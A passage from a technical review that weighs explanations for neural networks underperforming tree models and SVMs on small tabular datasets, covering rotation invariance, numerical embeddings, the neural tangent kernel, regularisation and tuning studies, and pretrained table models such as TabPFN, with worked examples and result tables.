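The second intervention changed the number of uninformative columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked each table's columns by their importance to a random forest and removed the least important first. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when half the columns were removed. They did poorly when trained only on the removed columns, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than duplicates of better ones. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the boosted trees, and adding columns of pure noise widened it. Similarly, *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the pretrained table model, reports that extra uninformative columns hurt MLPs and TabPFN itself, while LightGBM's boosted trees performed about the same.

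The third intervention rotated the columns. Take two columns, age and cholesterol, on a common scale centred on zero, and call them a and c. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

u = (a + c)/√2 and v = (c − a)/√2.

No information is lost, since a = (u − v)/√2, and the distance between any two patients is the same as before. But the rule "a > 0", which a tree can express in one cut, has become "u > v". Each cut can use only u or v, so the tree must approximate the diagonal line u = v with a staircase of many small cuts.

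When Grinsztajn and colleagues applied random rotations to all the columns of their tables, the ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, but the trees' accuracy fell below that of the neural networks. The drop was smaller when the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating.

Scarcity alone cannot explain this reversal. The rotated tables have as many rows as the originals and contain the same information, so if the networks had been behind only because 10,000 rows were too few, they should have stayed behind. The rotation removed the trees' ability to exploit columns that mean something individually. The networks did not get better, so the result is better evidence of why trees are good at tables than of why networks are bad at them. Rotation cannot fully explain the gap either. The FT Transformer, one of the two transformers in the benchmark, processes each column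 separately before mixing them, and it still trailed the trees on the original tables.

*ExcelFormer* (2023) reports a rotation test on tables with fewer than 300 rows, which is closer to the sizes at issue here. Models based on decision trees again lost the most performance. However, the test also added one noise column to each table for every real column, which exaggerates the value of being able to pick out relevant columns.

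Rotation does not cause this harm when individual columns have no meaning. *RoFE* (2026) describes a method for small datasets that combine a table with numerical summaries of other kinds of input. The method randomly rotates the summaries, leaves the table's columns unchanged, and averages the predictions over four rotations.

### What rotation invariance costs

Ng (2004) gave the theory behind the rotation test in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A learning method is rotation-invariant if rotating the inputs of every case, in both training and testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. An MLP has this property because each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and that sum stays the same if the weights rotate along with the inputs. The random starting weights usually come from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no direction,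 and each step of ordinary gradient training then keeps the weights rotated with the inputs. Such a network therefore cannot distinguish an original column, such as "age", from a mixture of columns, such as "0.6 × age + 0.8 × cholesterol".

Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem in which a simple threshold on a single column determines the label, but the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε to reach an error rate of ε, where n is the number of columns. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with n, provided that few columns matter.

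The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A rule that uses one column out of two might have weights (1, 0). Rotating the rule by 45 degrees changes its weights to about (0.71, −0.71) and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. L1 therefore favours rules that use few of the original columns. The more common L2 penalty is the sum of the squares, which is 1 in both cases, so logistic regression with L2 is rotation-invariant.

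To see how much the two growth rates differ, suppose both methods need 100 examples with ten columns. This number is made up, because the theory gives only the rates.

| Columns | Examples needed, linear growth | Examples needed, logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 400 |

A hospital with 300 patients and 1,000 measurements per patient would have just enough data for the second method, but about 3% of what the first method requires.

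Ng's simulation shows the same divergence. With 100 training examples and one relevant column, the error of L1 logistic regression stayed very low even with 1,000 columns, while the error of the L2 version quickly approached 50%, which is chance level. The two versions have the same number of weights and can express the same rules, so their errors should not differ under the crudest form of the data-scarcity argument, which relies on a raw count of parameters.

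The theorem describes the worst case, though. It guarantees that a hard problem exists, but a particular problem, such as predicting heart disease, may not be hard in this way. A table with eight columns, all of them informative, contains little that would mislead a rotation-invariant method. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to many practical networks. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that Adam, a popular training algorithm, breaks the invariance. Adam adjusts the step size of every weight separately, which ties training to the original columns. This may not matter much in practice, since rotation had little effect on the ResNet in Grinsztajn and colleagues' test.

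The weakness comes from the fully connected first layer, not from neural networks in general. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, studied a network in which each input reaches the output through its own chain of two weights. When one column determines the answer, the error of this "spindly" network grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns. A network with a fully connected first layer cannot learn the same problem efficiently from fewer examples than there are columns, whatever its later layers are.

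*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) compared a standard network with a spindly variant on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Both reached 85% accuracy. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the standard network was worse at ignoring them than the variant. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the theory to logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. A method that treats all directions alike has to fit the irrelevant ones too.

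### Why convolution is a good assumption for images

For images, a network with the right assumptions is easy to find. Convolution builds in two assumptions that are roughly true of photographs: a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and neighbouring pixels belong together. Li and colleagues asked how many examples these assumptions save. A wide enough fully connected network can reproduce any CNN by setting some weights to zero and making others equal, so the CNN's advantage must come from what training finds rather than from what the network can express.

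One of their proofs uses inputs of d random numbers and a target of the form α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d², with unknown coefficients α. A CNN can square each input separately, so it has only d coefficients to learn. A rotation turns the squares into a mixture of squares and products, such as x₁x₂, so a rotation-invariant method has to allow for all d(d + 1)/2 of these terms. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, a rotation-invariant method needs at least 4.25 million examples to bring the squared error down to a tenth of what always predicting zero would give, while 3,072 are enough for the CNN.

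Li and colleagues also found a single classification task on which the number of examples a CNN needs doesn't depend on d, while any rotation-invariant method needs a number proportional to d². The task is to say whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. They tried a version on real photographs from CIFAR-10, labelling each by whether its first colour channel was stronger than its second. CNNs with ten channels per layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of hidden units.

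These tasks are artificial, and the second result does not cover networks trained with Adam. For those, Li and colleagues used the task of classifying whether two white pixels in a strip of black ones touch. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not change the predictions of an MLP trained with Adam, so it starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. On a strip of 1,000 pixels, it needs at least 100 examples to reduce its error to 25%. A CNN trained on seven examples has a 95% chance of making no errors.

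An SVM with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is also rotation-invariant, so the same lower bounds apply to it. If built-in assumptions determine which classifier performs better, a CNN should outperform this SVM on small image datasets, even if an MLP loses to the same kind of SVM on small tables.

### Giving each column its own treatment

Tables have no neighbouring pixels, but a network can still treat columns separately. In *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022) turned every number in a table into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the network mixed the columns. One version divides the range of a column into bins. With cholesterol bins of 190–220, 220–250 and 250–290, patient G's value of 255 becomes (1, 1, 0.125), because the first two bins are full and the third is an eighth full. A small decision tree can also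 choose the edges of the bins. With an edge at 265, where the tree in the heart example made its second cut, the last number stays at zero up to 265 and then starts to rise, so the network's input already contains something close to the tree's cut. Another version applies sine and cosine functions to each value, with frequencies that the network learns.

These embeddings break rotation invariance because they act on one column at a time. In a rotated table, they would act on u and v instead of age and cholesterol.

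Gorishniy and colleagues compared 17 models on eleven datasets chosen to favour boosted trees, averaging several networks or several boosted models for each result. The plain MLP had an average rank of 8.5. Wave-based embeddings improved its rank to 3.0, slightly ahead of CatBoost's 3.6. On Californian house prices, using bins chosen by decision trees cut the MLP's error from 0.486 to 0.435, about the same as XGBoost's 0.434.

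It is less clear why the embeddings work. Grinsztajn and colleagues suspect that breaking the invariance is a key part of the reason, since very different embeddings all seem to help. But waves and bins also make jagged functions easier to fit, so the improvement could equally come from weakening the bias towards smoothness. The simplest embedding helps a little to distinguish the two explanations. It only multiplies each value by a list of learned weights, so it doesn't let the MLP express any new functions. It still tended to improve the results, for example from 0.495 to 0.475 on the house prices for a single network. That gain must come from how the network trains. Like Warmuth and colleagues' spindly network, this embedding gives each input its own weights before any mixing. Gorishniy and colleagues say that the effect of embeddings on training still needs explaining. Their smallest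 dataset has 9,873 rows, so these results, like the main benchmark, don't cover very small tables.

### The trouble with the SVM

The support-vector machine (SVM) is a problem for this view. In Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' comparison, the SVM with a Gaussian kernel ranked well ahead of the best committee of MLPs, yet it is just as rotation-invariant as an MLP. Its kernel depends only on the distance between two patients, which a rotation doesn't change, and Ng lists the SVM among the methods to which the theorem applies. The SVM is also biased towards smooth functions. Rahaman and colleagues note that a machine with a Gaussian kernel produces very smooth functions, and that the number of Gaussians it needs grows in proportion to how often the target changes sign.

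The SVM and the MLP share two biases, so those biases cannot explain why one beats the other. The user of an SVM chooses the kernel width, which controls how smooth the function is, so a tuned SVM might have an advantage over an MLP that is too smooth. That advantage would come from tuning rather than from the SVM lacking an assumption that the MLP makes.

The random forest results fit this view better, though not perfectly. If rotation invariance hurts performance on small tables, forests should beat both SVMs and MLPs. They did on McElfresh and colleagues' smallest datasets, but in Wainberg and colleagues' recalculation the top-ranked forest and the Gaussian SVM performed about equally well. Perhaps the older UCI tables have fewer useless columns, so the invariance does less harm there.

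### How far the two views differ

Wrong assumptions and too few examples are compatible explanations, since a network can need more data because its assumptions are wrong for the table. Ng's theorem and the results of Li and colleagues both concern the number of examples a method needs. Given enough rows, a rotation-invariant network does learn that only one column matters.

If flexibility alone were the problem, the shortfall would depend mainly on the network. If assumptions matter, it also depends on the table, and should be small when there are a few informative columns and large when there are hundreds of useless ones. Changing the network's first layer should then help even without more rows, as it did for Gorishniy and colleagues. The gap also seemed to narrow in most cases when Grinsztajn and colleagues allowed 50,000 training rows, but this can't settle which view is right, because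 more rows should help under either.

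## Third view: the gap is small and comes from how networks are trained

The two explanations above attribute the network's weakness to the method itself. A simpler possibility is that the gap on small datasets is only a point or two of accuracy, and that much of it comes from how researchers train the networks, for instance with settings meant for far larger datasets. If so, better training should close most of the gap without more data.

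### A large network with no tuning

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had tested only small, shallow networks. Olson and colleagues took 116 of the same UCI datasets and trained a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units on each, using identical settings every time. With the collection's median of 15 columns and 601 training rows, such a network has about 93,000 parameters, or roughly 155 per row, which matches the average they report. The network usually fitted every training label within a few dozen passes through the data. They compared it with a random forest of 500 trees, also untuned.

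The forest was more accurate than the network on 72 of the 116 datasets, with an average lead of 2.4 points across the whole collection. The gap would have been much larger if flexibility alone ruined predictions on small samples. A second version of the network used dropout, which switches off a random share of the units (here 15%) at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others. All the units stay on for the final predictions, which therefore resemble an average over many networks with some units missing. Dropout cut the forest's average lead to 1.5 points. The forest's lead over each version was statistically significant, but the difference between the two versions was not.

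The gap between the network and the forest is much larger on some datasets than on average. On monks-2, an artificial dataset, the network scored 90.3% and the forest 62.9%, below the 65.0% from always guessing the more common class. The label in monks-2 depends on whether exactly two of six columns take their first value. An MLP can count across columns by adding them up, but a tree that splits on one column at a time needs a separate branch for almost every combination. This gap comes more from inductive bias than from training practice.

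### One network as a committee

Olson and colleagues suggest that a large network predicts well on small samples because it already works somewhat like a forest. The last hidden layer passes 100 numbers, u₁(x) to u₁₀₀(x), to the final unit, which adds them up with weights:

f(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + w₁₀₀u₁₀₀(x).

Each weight can be split into ten parts that add up to it. A weight of 0.6, for example, might become 0.9, −0.3 and eight zeros. The first part of every weight defines one sub-network, the second part defines another, and so on. The ten sub-networks' scores add up to the original network's score, so the network is equivalent to an ensemble of ten sub-networks.

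A network can be split into sub-networks in infinitely many ways, most of them uninteresting. Olson and colleagues therefore required each sub-network to use at most a random half of the 100 units and to classify every training example correctly. They searched for suitable weights with linear programming, a standard method for solving problems made up of linear equations and inequalities. In several experiments with shallower networks, they found no solution.

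In their simulation with 400 noisy points, they split the network into eight sub-networks. The sub-networks labelled between 79% and 82% of new points correctly, and the whole network labelled 85% correctly. Combining the sub-networks helped because they made partly different mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.6. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, the correlation was only about 0.25, and the whole network beat its best sub-network. On Australian credit data, however, the best sub-network did about 6% better than the whole network.

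A reviewer for the conference that published Olson and colleagues' study called the requirement of perfect training accuracy a fundamental weakness, because models that fit every label would do very badly on some datasets. The reviewer also noted that a forest gives its trees equal votes, whereas the sub-networks' weights are fitted to the training data. The study also did not show that networks with less correlated parts predict better. The reviewer read the main comparison as a defeat for the networks and considered it "a rather weak finding" that they hadn't collapsed.

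The sub-networks also all come from one training run and share the same hidden layers, so their disagreements don't measure how much the predictions would change with new starting weights or a new sample of patients, which is the variance that matters for the data-scarcity argument.

### The neural tangent kernel

*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) eliminates the variance from random starting weights by using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed similarity measure that describes how an infinitely wide network learns.

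Let f(x) be a network's output for patient x, and let ∂f(x)/∂w_p be the rate at which that output changes as weight w_p increases. The kernel for two patients is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂w_p · ∂f(x′)/∂w_p,

summed over all the weights. It is large when the same weights push both outputs in the same direction. When training reduces the squared error with steps of size η, each step changes w_p by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∂f(xᵢ)/∂w_p. Multiplying each of these changes by its effect on patient G, and adding them up, gives

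change in f(G) ≈ −η Σᵢ Θ(G, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training patient's error therefore moves G's prediction in proportion to that patient's similarity to G. Suppose there are two training patients, one sick (+1) and one healthy (−1), and all outputs start at zero. If G's similarity is 0.9 to the sick patient and 0.6 to the healthy one, then in a step with η = 0.1 the sick patient's error raises G's output by 0.09 and the healthy patient's lowers it by 0.06, for a net increase of 0.03.

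In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random start and changes during training. Tan, Wu and Huang (2021), in *Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel*, summarise what happens as the layers become infinitely wide: Θ settles on a fixed formula at the start and then stays constant. Every training step now follows the same rule, and if the initial outputs are close to zero, training ends at

f(G) = Θ(G, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

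where Θ(G, X) lists G's similarities to the training patients, Θ(X, X) holds their similarities to one another, and y holds their labels. If the two patients in the example have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, the formula gives f(G) = 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, so G is classified as sick. The result no longer depends on any random weights.

For one hidden layer, and measurements scaled so that every patient's list has length 1, Arora and colleagues' general formula reduces to

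Θ = [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / π,

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The similarity is 2 for identical patients, 0.94 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. Rotating the columns doesn't change the angles, so the NTK is just as rotation-invariant as the Gaussian kernel.

### A network's kernel inside an SVM

Arora and colleagues used the NTK as the kernel in an SVM and tested it on 90 of the UCI datasets, half of them with 583 examples or fewer and none with more than 5,000. They also trained two versions of finite networks with one to five hidden layers of 512 units, one with He initialization, a common way of drawing the starting weights, and the other with the scaling that the theory assumes. The figures for the other classifiers come from Fernández-Delgado and colleagues.

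| Classifier | Average accuracy (%) | Average rank | Datasets with at least 95% of the best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, NTK | 81.95 | 28.34 | 72.22 |
| Random forest | 81.56 | 33.51 | 67.78 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 81.03 | 35.76 | 72.22 |
| Finite network, NTK scaling | 81.02 | 38.06 | 60.00 |
| Finite network, He initialization | 80.88 | 40.97 | 65.56 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 78.21 | 38.44 | 62.22 |

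The NTK beat the forest on 42 datasets and lost on 40. The finite networks trailed the forest by 0.5 to 0.7 points and were about level with the Gaussian SVM. The ranks make the networks look worse than the accuracies do. On one ozone dataset, for instance, a network was 0.25 points behind the polynomial SVM but ranked 56 places below it. Arora and colleagues chose settings the same way as the original study, so the test-data leak that Wainberg and colleagues criticised affects these scores too.

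It is unclear whether the top result counts as a win for networks, because the winning classifier is an SVM whose kernel, the NTK, is derived from a network. Arora and colleagues note that the equivalence with an infinitely wide network is known for kernel regression but not for SVMs. In *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Geifman and colleagues (2020) showed that the NTK closely resembles the Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖), which was already a standard tool, and found that the two perform almost identically on real data. The Laplace kernel permits rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel, which favours very smooth ones. The NTK may therefore have beaten the Gaussian SVM because its smoothness assumption was better, not because of anything peculiar to networks.

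Arora and colleagues attribute the NTK's lead over finite networks to lower variance. The kernel's accuracy was within 5 points of the network's on every dataset, which suggests that the two learn similar rules, but only the network starts from random weights. This explanation would support the variance version of the data-scarcity argument. Averaging many finite networks trained from different starting weights would test it more directly, but the study didn't include this test.

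The result fits less well with the view that rotation invariance is the main reason neural networks do worse on small tabular datasets, since the NTK is rotation invariant and still matched the random forest.

### Photographs with few examples per class

Arora and colleagues also trained a convolutional version of the kernel on small random samples of CIFAR-10 and compared it with ResNet-34, a deep CNN.

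| Training images in total | ResNet-34 accuracy (%) | 14-layer convolutional NTK accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59 | 15.33 |
| 20 | 17.50 | 18.79 |
| 40 | 19.52 | 21.34 |
| 80 | 23.32 | 25.48 |
| 160 | 28.30 | 30.48 |
| 320 | 33.15 | 36.57 |
| 640 | 41.66 | 42.63 |
| 1,280 | 49.14 | 48.86 |

Arora and colleagues claim in their abstract that the kernel consistently beats ResNet-34 when trained on 10 to 640 images. ResNet-34 overtakes it at 1,280, but its lead is much smaller than the variation between samples. These results resemble the usual chart for the data-scarcity argument, in which networks overtake classical methods as the dataset grows, but ResNet-34 ran with its default settings.

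*A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) repeated the experiment with a simpler CNN, with four convolutional layers and heavy dropout. This network beat the kernel at every sample size, by roughly 3 to 5 points. Both studies reported each network's best test accuracy during training, which inflates the networks' results somewhat. ResNet-34 had the same advantage and still scored below the kernel, so the choice of network decided whether networks or kernels did better at these sizes.

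In a second set of experiments, Brigato and Iocchi measured the effects of dropout and of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, in this case shifted or mirrored ones. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Images per class | Simple CNN | With dropout | With dropout and augmentation | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
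| 10 | 30.1 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| 160 | 50.6 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 44.7 | 60.3 |
| 640 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 62.3 | 79.4 |

Augmentation improved ResNet-20 by almost 16 points with 160 images per class, bringing it level with the simple CNN. With 10 images per class it added only about 3 points, so better training did not make up for an extreme shortage of images. The number of parameters again explains little, since ResNet-20 has fewer (about 273,000) than the simple CNN (398,000), and narrower versions of the simple CNN did slightly worse than the wide one.

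*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) focused on tuning the step size and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. A CNN trained on 500 photographs, 50 for each of ten classes, reached about 46% accuracy with typical default settings and about 58% with the best combination. The search required care because the best settings lay close to others that made training fail.

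After similar tuning on six image datasets, the ordinary network averaged 67.9%, beating seven of the eight methods that other researchers had designed for small data. Only Harmonic Networks did better, averaging 68.7%. Earlier papers had reported much lower scores for the ordinary network. On ImageNet photographs with 50 images per class, one paper reported 26.4%, whereas Brigato and colleagues reached 45.0% with the same architecture. Much of the apparent progress in learning from few images had come from comparing tuned new methods with untuned old ones. Their benchmark didn't include a forest or an SVM, so it shows how much networks can lose through poor settings but not whether they would beat classical classifiers.

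The right settings also depend on the amount of data. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) trained networks on 50% and then 10% of the images, keeping weight decay and dropout at strengths chosen for the full dataset. Networks with both generally did worse than networks with neither, and the difference grew as the data shrank. Augmentation continued to help. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) also concludes that the usual defaults are inadequate when data are scarce, and recommends stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

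### Combining regularisers on tables

Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, argued that MLPs do badly on tables because researchers apply too few regularisers at once. They kept the architecture fixed at nine hidden layers of 512 units and used an automated search to choose, for each dataset, which of 13 regularisers to apply and how strongly. These included dropout, weight decay, averaging copies of the network saved at different points in training, and mix-up, which augments the data by blending pairs of examples. For example, mixing 70% of patient B with 30% of patient A creates a patient aged 44.5 with a blood pressure of 137, a cholesterol of 260, and a label that is 70% sick.

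The 40 datasets had between 452 and 416,188 rows. The MLP with combined regularisers beat XGBoost on 26 of them, lost on 12 and tied on two. It also beat the same MLP without regularisation on 35 and the MLP with only dropout on 30. XGBoost and the other boosted trees had the same amount of tuning time as the MLP, but the study did not include a random forest or SVM.

Only six of the datasets had 1,000 rows or fewer. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight:

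| Dataset | Rows | MLP, no regularisation (%) | MLP, dropout only (%) | MLP, combined regularisers (%) | XGBoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrhythmia | 452 | 38.0 | 38.7 | 61.5 | 48.8 |
| australian | 690 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| blood | 748 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
| vehicle | 846 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| anneal | 898 | 84.1 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 74.6 | 68.9 |

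The unregularised MLP beats XGBoost on three of the six datasets, and the fully regularised one on five. Most of the improvement comes from arrhythmia, which has hundreds of columns and few rows, and dropout alone hardly helped there. Kadra and colleagues split each dataset only once into training, validation and test rows, so the arrhythmia score depends on about 90 test cases, and the 2.6-point loss on australian amounts to three or four people. The tally over all 40 datasets is stronger evidence than any of these six results.

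### Can tuning be trusted on small data?

Kadra and colleagues let their search run for up to four days and try up to 760 combinations for each dataset. On arrhythmia, they compared the combinations on about 90 validation rows, few enough for luck to affect the choice. A researcher with 200 patients would have even fewer validation rows.

The value of the search depends on how much the settings matter. Brigato and colleagues chose theirs using about 200 validation images, a sample on which a network's measured accuracy of 58% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The tuned network scored 12 points higher than the default one on 10,000 separate test images, so the improvement was clearly real. However, a search on so few examples could easily miss a difference of one or two points, which is the usual gap between networks and forests on small tabular datasets.

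Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, avoided much of this problem by choosing the settings on other datasets. They developed RealMLP, an MLP with three hidden layers of 256 units, and fixed its default settings using 118 datasets, then tested it on 90 different ones. A user with a small table can start from these defaults instead of searching for settings. The defaults transferred well to the new datasets, where tuning RealMLP separately for each dataset did not help much more than it had on the original ones.

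Part of the improvement comes from preparing the data. RealMLP subtracts each column's median, divides by the distance between its upper and lower quartiles, and squeezes the result z smoothly into the range from −3 to 3 with

z / √(1 + (z/3)²).

If someone typed patient B's cholesterol as 2,900 instead of 290, z would be about 86, but the network would receive 3.0. Other changes affect the step size during training, the starting weights and the amount of dropout.

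Some of RealMLP's changes instead alter the network's assumptions, by treating the original columns as meaningful. RealMLP learns a separate weight for each column before the columns mix, much like Warmuth and colleagues' spindly network, and it uses wave-based embeddings similar to Gorishniy and colleagues'. Holzmüller and colleagues found that these architectural changes help on their own, but the other changes matter at least as much. RealMLP's success therefore supports the second view as well as the third.

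RealMLP had a lower average error than boosted trees on the 90 new datasets. On Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark, it was worse than CatBoost at classification and about equal at regression. All the datasets had at least 1,000 rows, and Holzmüller and colleagues say it is unclear how well the default settings work on very small ones.

TabArena is the broadest comparison of tuned networks as of 2025. Erickson and colleagues selected 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined and tested up to 201 settings for each method, using eightfold cross-validation. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, they repeated this over 30 divisions into training and test data, requiring up to 48,240 training runs per method on each dataset. The best networks trained from scratch equalled or beat boosted trees, provided that the researchers averaged models with different settings instead of using the single best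 one. The variance explanation would predict this need for averaging.

On the smaller datasets, however, pretrained table models did best, even without tuning. The highest TabArena ratings that developers had reported by November 2026 also belonged to pretrained models. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, so their results don't show whether careful training would be enough for a network trained on data from 200 patients.

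## Fourth view: networks lack prior knowledge, which pretraining can supply

On the fourth view, networks trained from scratch do badly on small datasets because they lack prior knowledge, which pretraining on other data can supply. A statistician who looks at the table of patients A to F has seen many other tables, so she expects some columns to be irrelevant, some effects to appear only above a threshold, and a few labels to be wrong. An MLP with random starting weights starts without this knowledge and must learn everything from six rows. For tables, the main evidence for this view comes from TabPFN and its successors.

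### Learning from artificial tables

Pretraining is harder for tables than for photographs. Fur looks much the same in any collection of pictures, but the number 145 may be a blood pressure in one table and a price in another. Hollmann and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining TabPFN on computer-generated tables with no real-world content.

1. The program draws a random causal graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop.
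2. For each row of the table, it puts random numbers into the points that have no causes and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network with random weights or a random decision tree, and adds noise.
3. It picks some points at random to be the columns and another to be the label. The other points stay hidden.
4. It makes some tables messier by distorting columns, rounding values into bins or deleting entries.
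5. It hides the labels of some rows. A transformer receives the table and predicts the hidden labels, and training adjusts the transformer's weights slightly to make the true labels more probable.

A hidden point may affect both a column and the label, so the column predicts the label without causing it. Some graphs have separate pieces, which produce columns unrelated to the label. Hollmann and colleagues repeated the procedure on about 130 million tables, each with up to 2,048 training rows and 160 columns. This took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

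After that the weights stay fixed. A hospital gives the network its whole table, with G's label missing, and reads off G's probability of disease from a single pass. TabPFN keeps a list of numbers for each cell, or in some versions for each pair of cells. In every layer, it first updates each cell's list using the rest of the row, so it can combine G's cholesterol with G's age. It then updates the list using the same column in the labelled rows, so it can compare G's cholesterol with that of A to F. New patients don't affect one another's predictions.

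This removes two of the disadvantages that networks have on small datasets, according to the data-scarcity argument. G's prediction still depends on which six patients are in the sample, but it no longer depends on random starting weights, because every hospital uses the same pretrained ones. The hospital also doesn't have to compare network sizes and step sizes on thirty validation patients. The remaining settings mostly concern data preparation, and Hollmann and colleagues chose the defaults on separate development datasets, much as Holzmüller and colleagues did for RealMLP.

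### The artificial tables as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior says how probable each possible explanation is before any data arrive. For TabPFN the explanations are the mechanisms that the program can generate, and a mechanism's prior probability is how often the program generates it. If D stands for the labelled rows and φ for a mechanism, the Bayesian prediction for a new row x is

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D),

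summed over all mechanisms. Each mechanism makes its own prediction, and the sum weights it by how plausible the mechanism is in light of the data.

Suppose the program could generate only two mechanisms, each equally often. The age rule makes patients over 59.5 sick with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.1. The cholesterol rule uses the same two probabilities above and below a cholesterol of 220. Only patient B contradicts the age rule, so the probability of the labels of A to F under that rule is 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059. Patients D and F contradict the cholesterol rule, so the probability under that rule is 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066. Given these labels, the age rule therefore has a probability of 0.9 and the cholesterol rule 0.1. Patient G is 55 and has a cholesterol of 255, so the age rule gives G a 0.1 probability of being sick and the cholesterol rule gives 0.9. Weighting each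 prediction by the probability of its rule gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Computing this sum would be infeasible with a realistic range of mechanisms, so TabPFN instead trains a network on artificial tables to predict hidden labels. Among all the artificial tables that match A to F exactly and also contain a row like G, 18% have "sick" as G's hidden label. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label, and its average over these tables is lowest when the network gives "sick" a probability of 0.18. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited artificial tables, a large enough network and successful training, the network's output would equal the Bayesian prediction for the program's prior.

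If the program generated the cholesterol rule nine times as often as the age rule, the two would end up equally plausible, and G's predicted probability would rise from 0.18 to 0.5. With sixty patients, ten like each of A to F, the data would be 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as probable under the age rule as under the cholesterol rule, and the prediction would be 0.1 under either prior. The benefit of a good prior and the harm from a bad one should therefore both be largest on small tables and shrink as rows accumulate.

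### Results on small tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, all real, with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They split each dataset ten times into 90% training and 10% test rows. For classification they used ROC AUC. With two classes, such as sick and healthy patients, this is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher predicted probability of being sick than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0.

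| Task | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (AUC) | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression (root mean squared error) | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The rescaling makes the differences look large. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, rescaled scores of 0.939 and 0.752 would correspond to AUCs of 0.894 and 0.875, a difference of about 0.02.

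The comparison also included SVMs, random forests and MLPs. With default settings, CatBoost was TabPFN's strongest rival in classification, scoring 0.752. Even after four hours of tuning per dataset, no rival matched untuned TabPFN, which took 2.8 seconds on average.

Some of the smaller experiments are relevant to the earlier explanations. When Hollmann and colleagues fitted simple curves, an ordinary MLP did badly on a step function, as expected from the bias towards smoothness, but TabPFN approximated it well. TabPFN is also a neural network, so this bias isn't inherent in networks. Adding uninformative columns hardly affected TabPFN, although it had hurt the 2022 version. This may be because the newer program makes tables with irrelevant columns, but Hollmann and colleagues had also redesigned the network. With half of the training rows, TabPFN did as well as the next best method did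 with all of them.

Other groups have since built models of the same kind. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about 28 million parameters, pretrained only on artificial tables. Without tuning, the network outperformed a version of TabPFN-2.5 that used tuning, averaging and further training on real tables. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the pretrained models leading the TabArena leaderboard in November 2026 included TabPFN-3.5, LimiX-2, TabFM and Kumo-Tabular. Seldon ranked fourth of 109 entries, and a version an eighth of its size ranked seventh.

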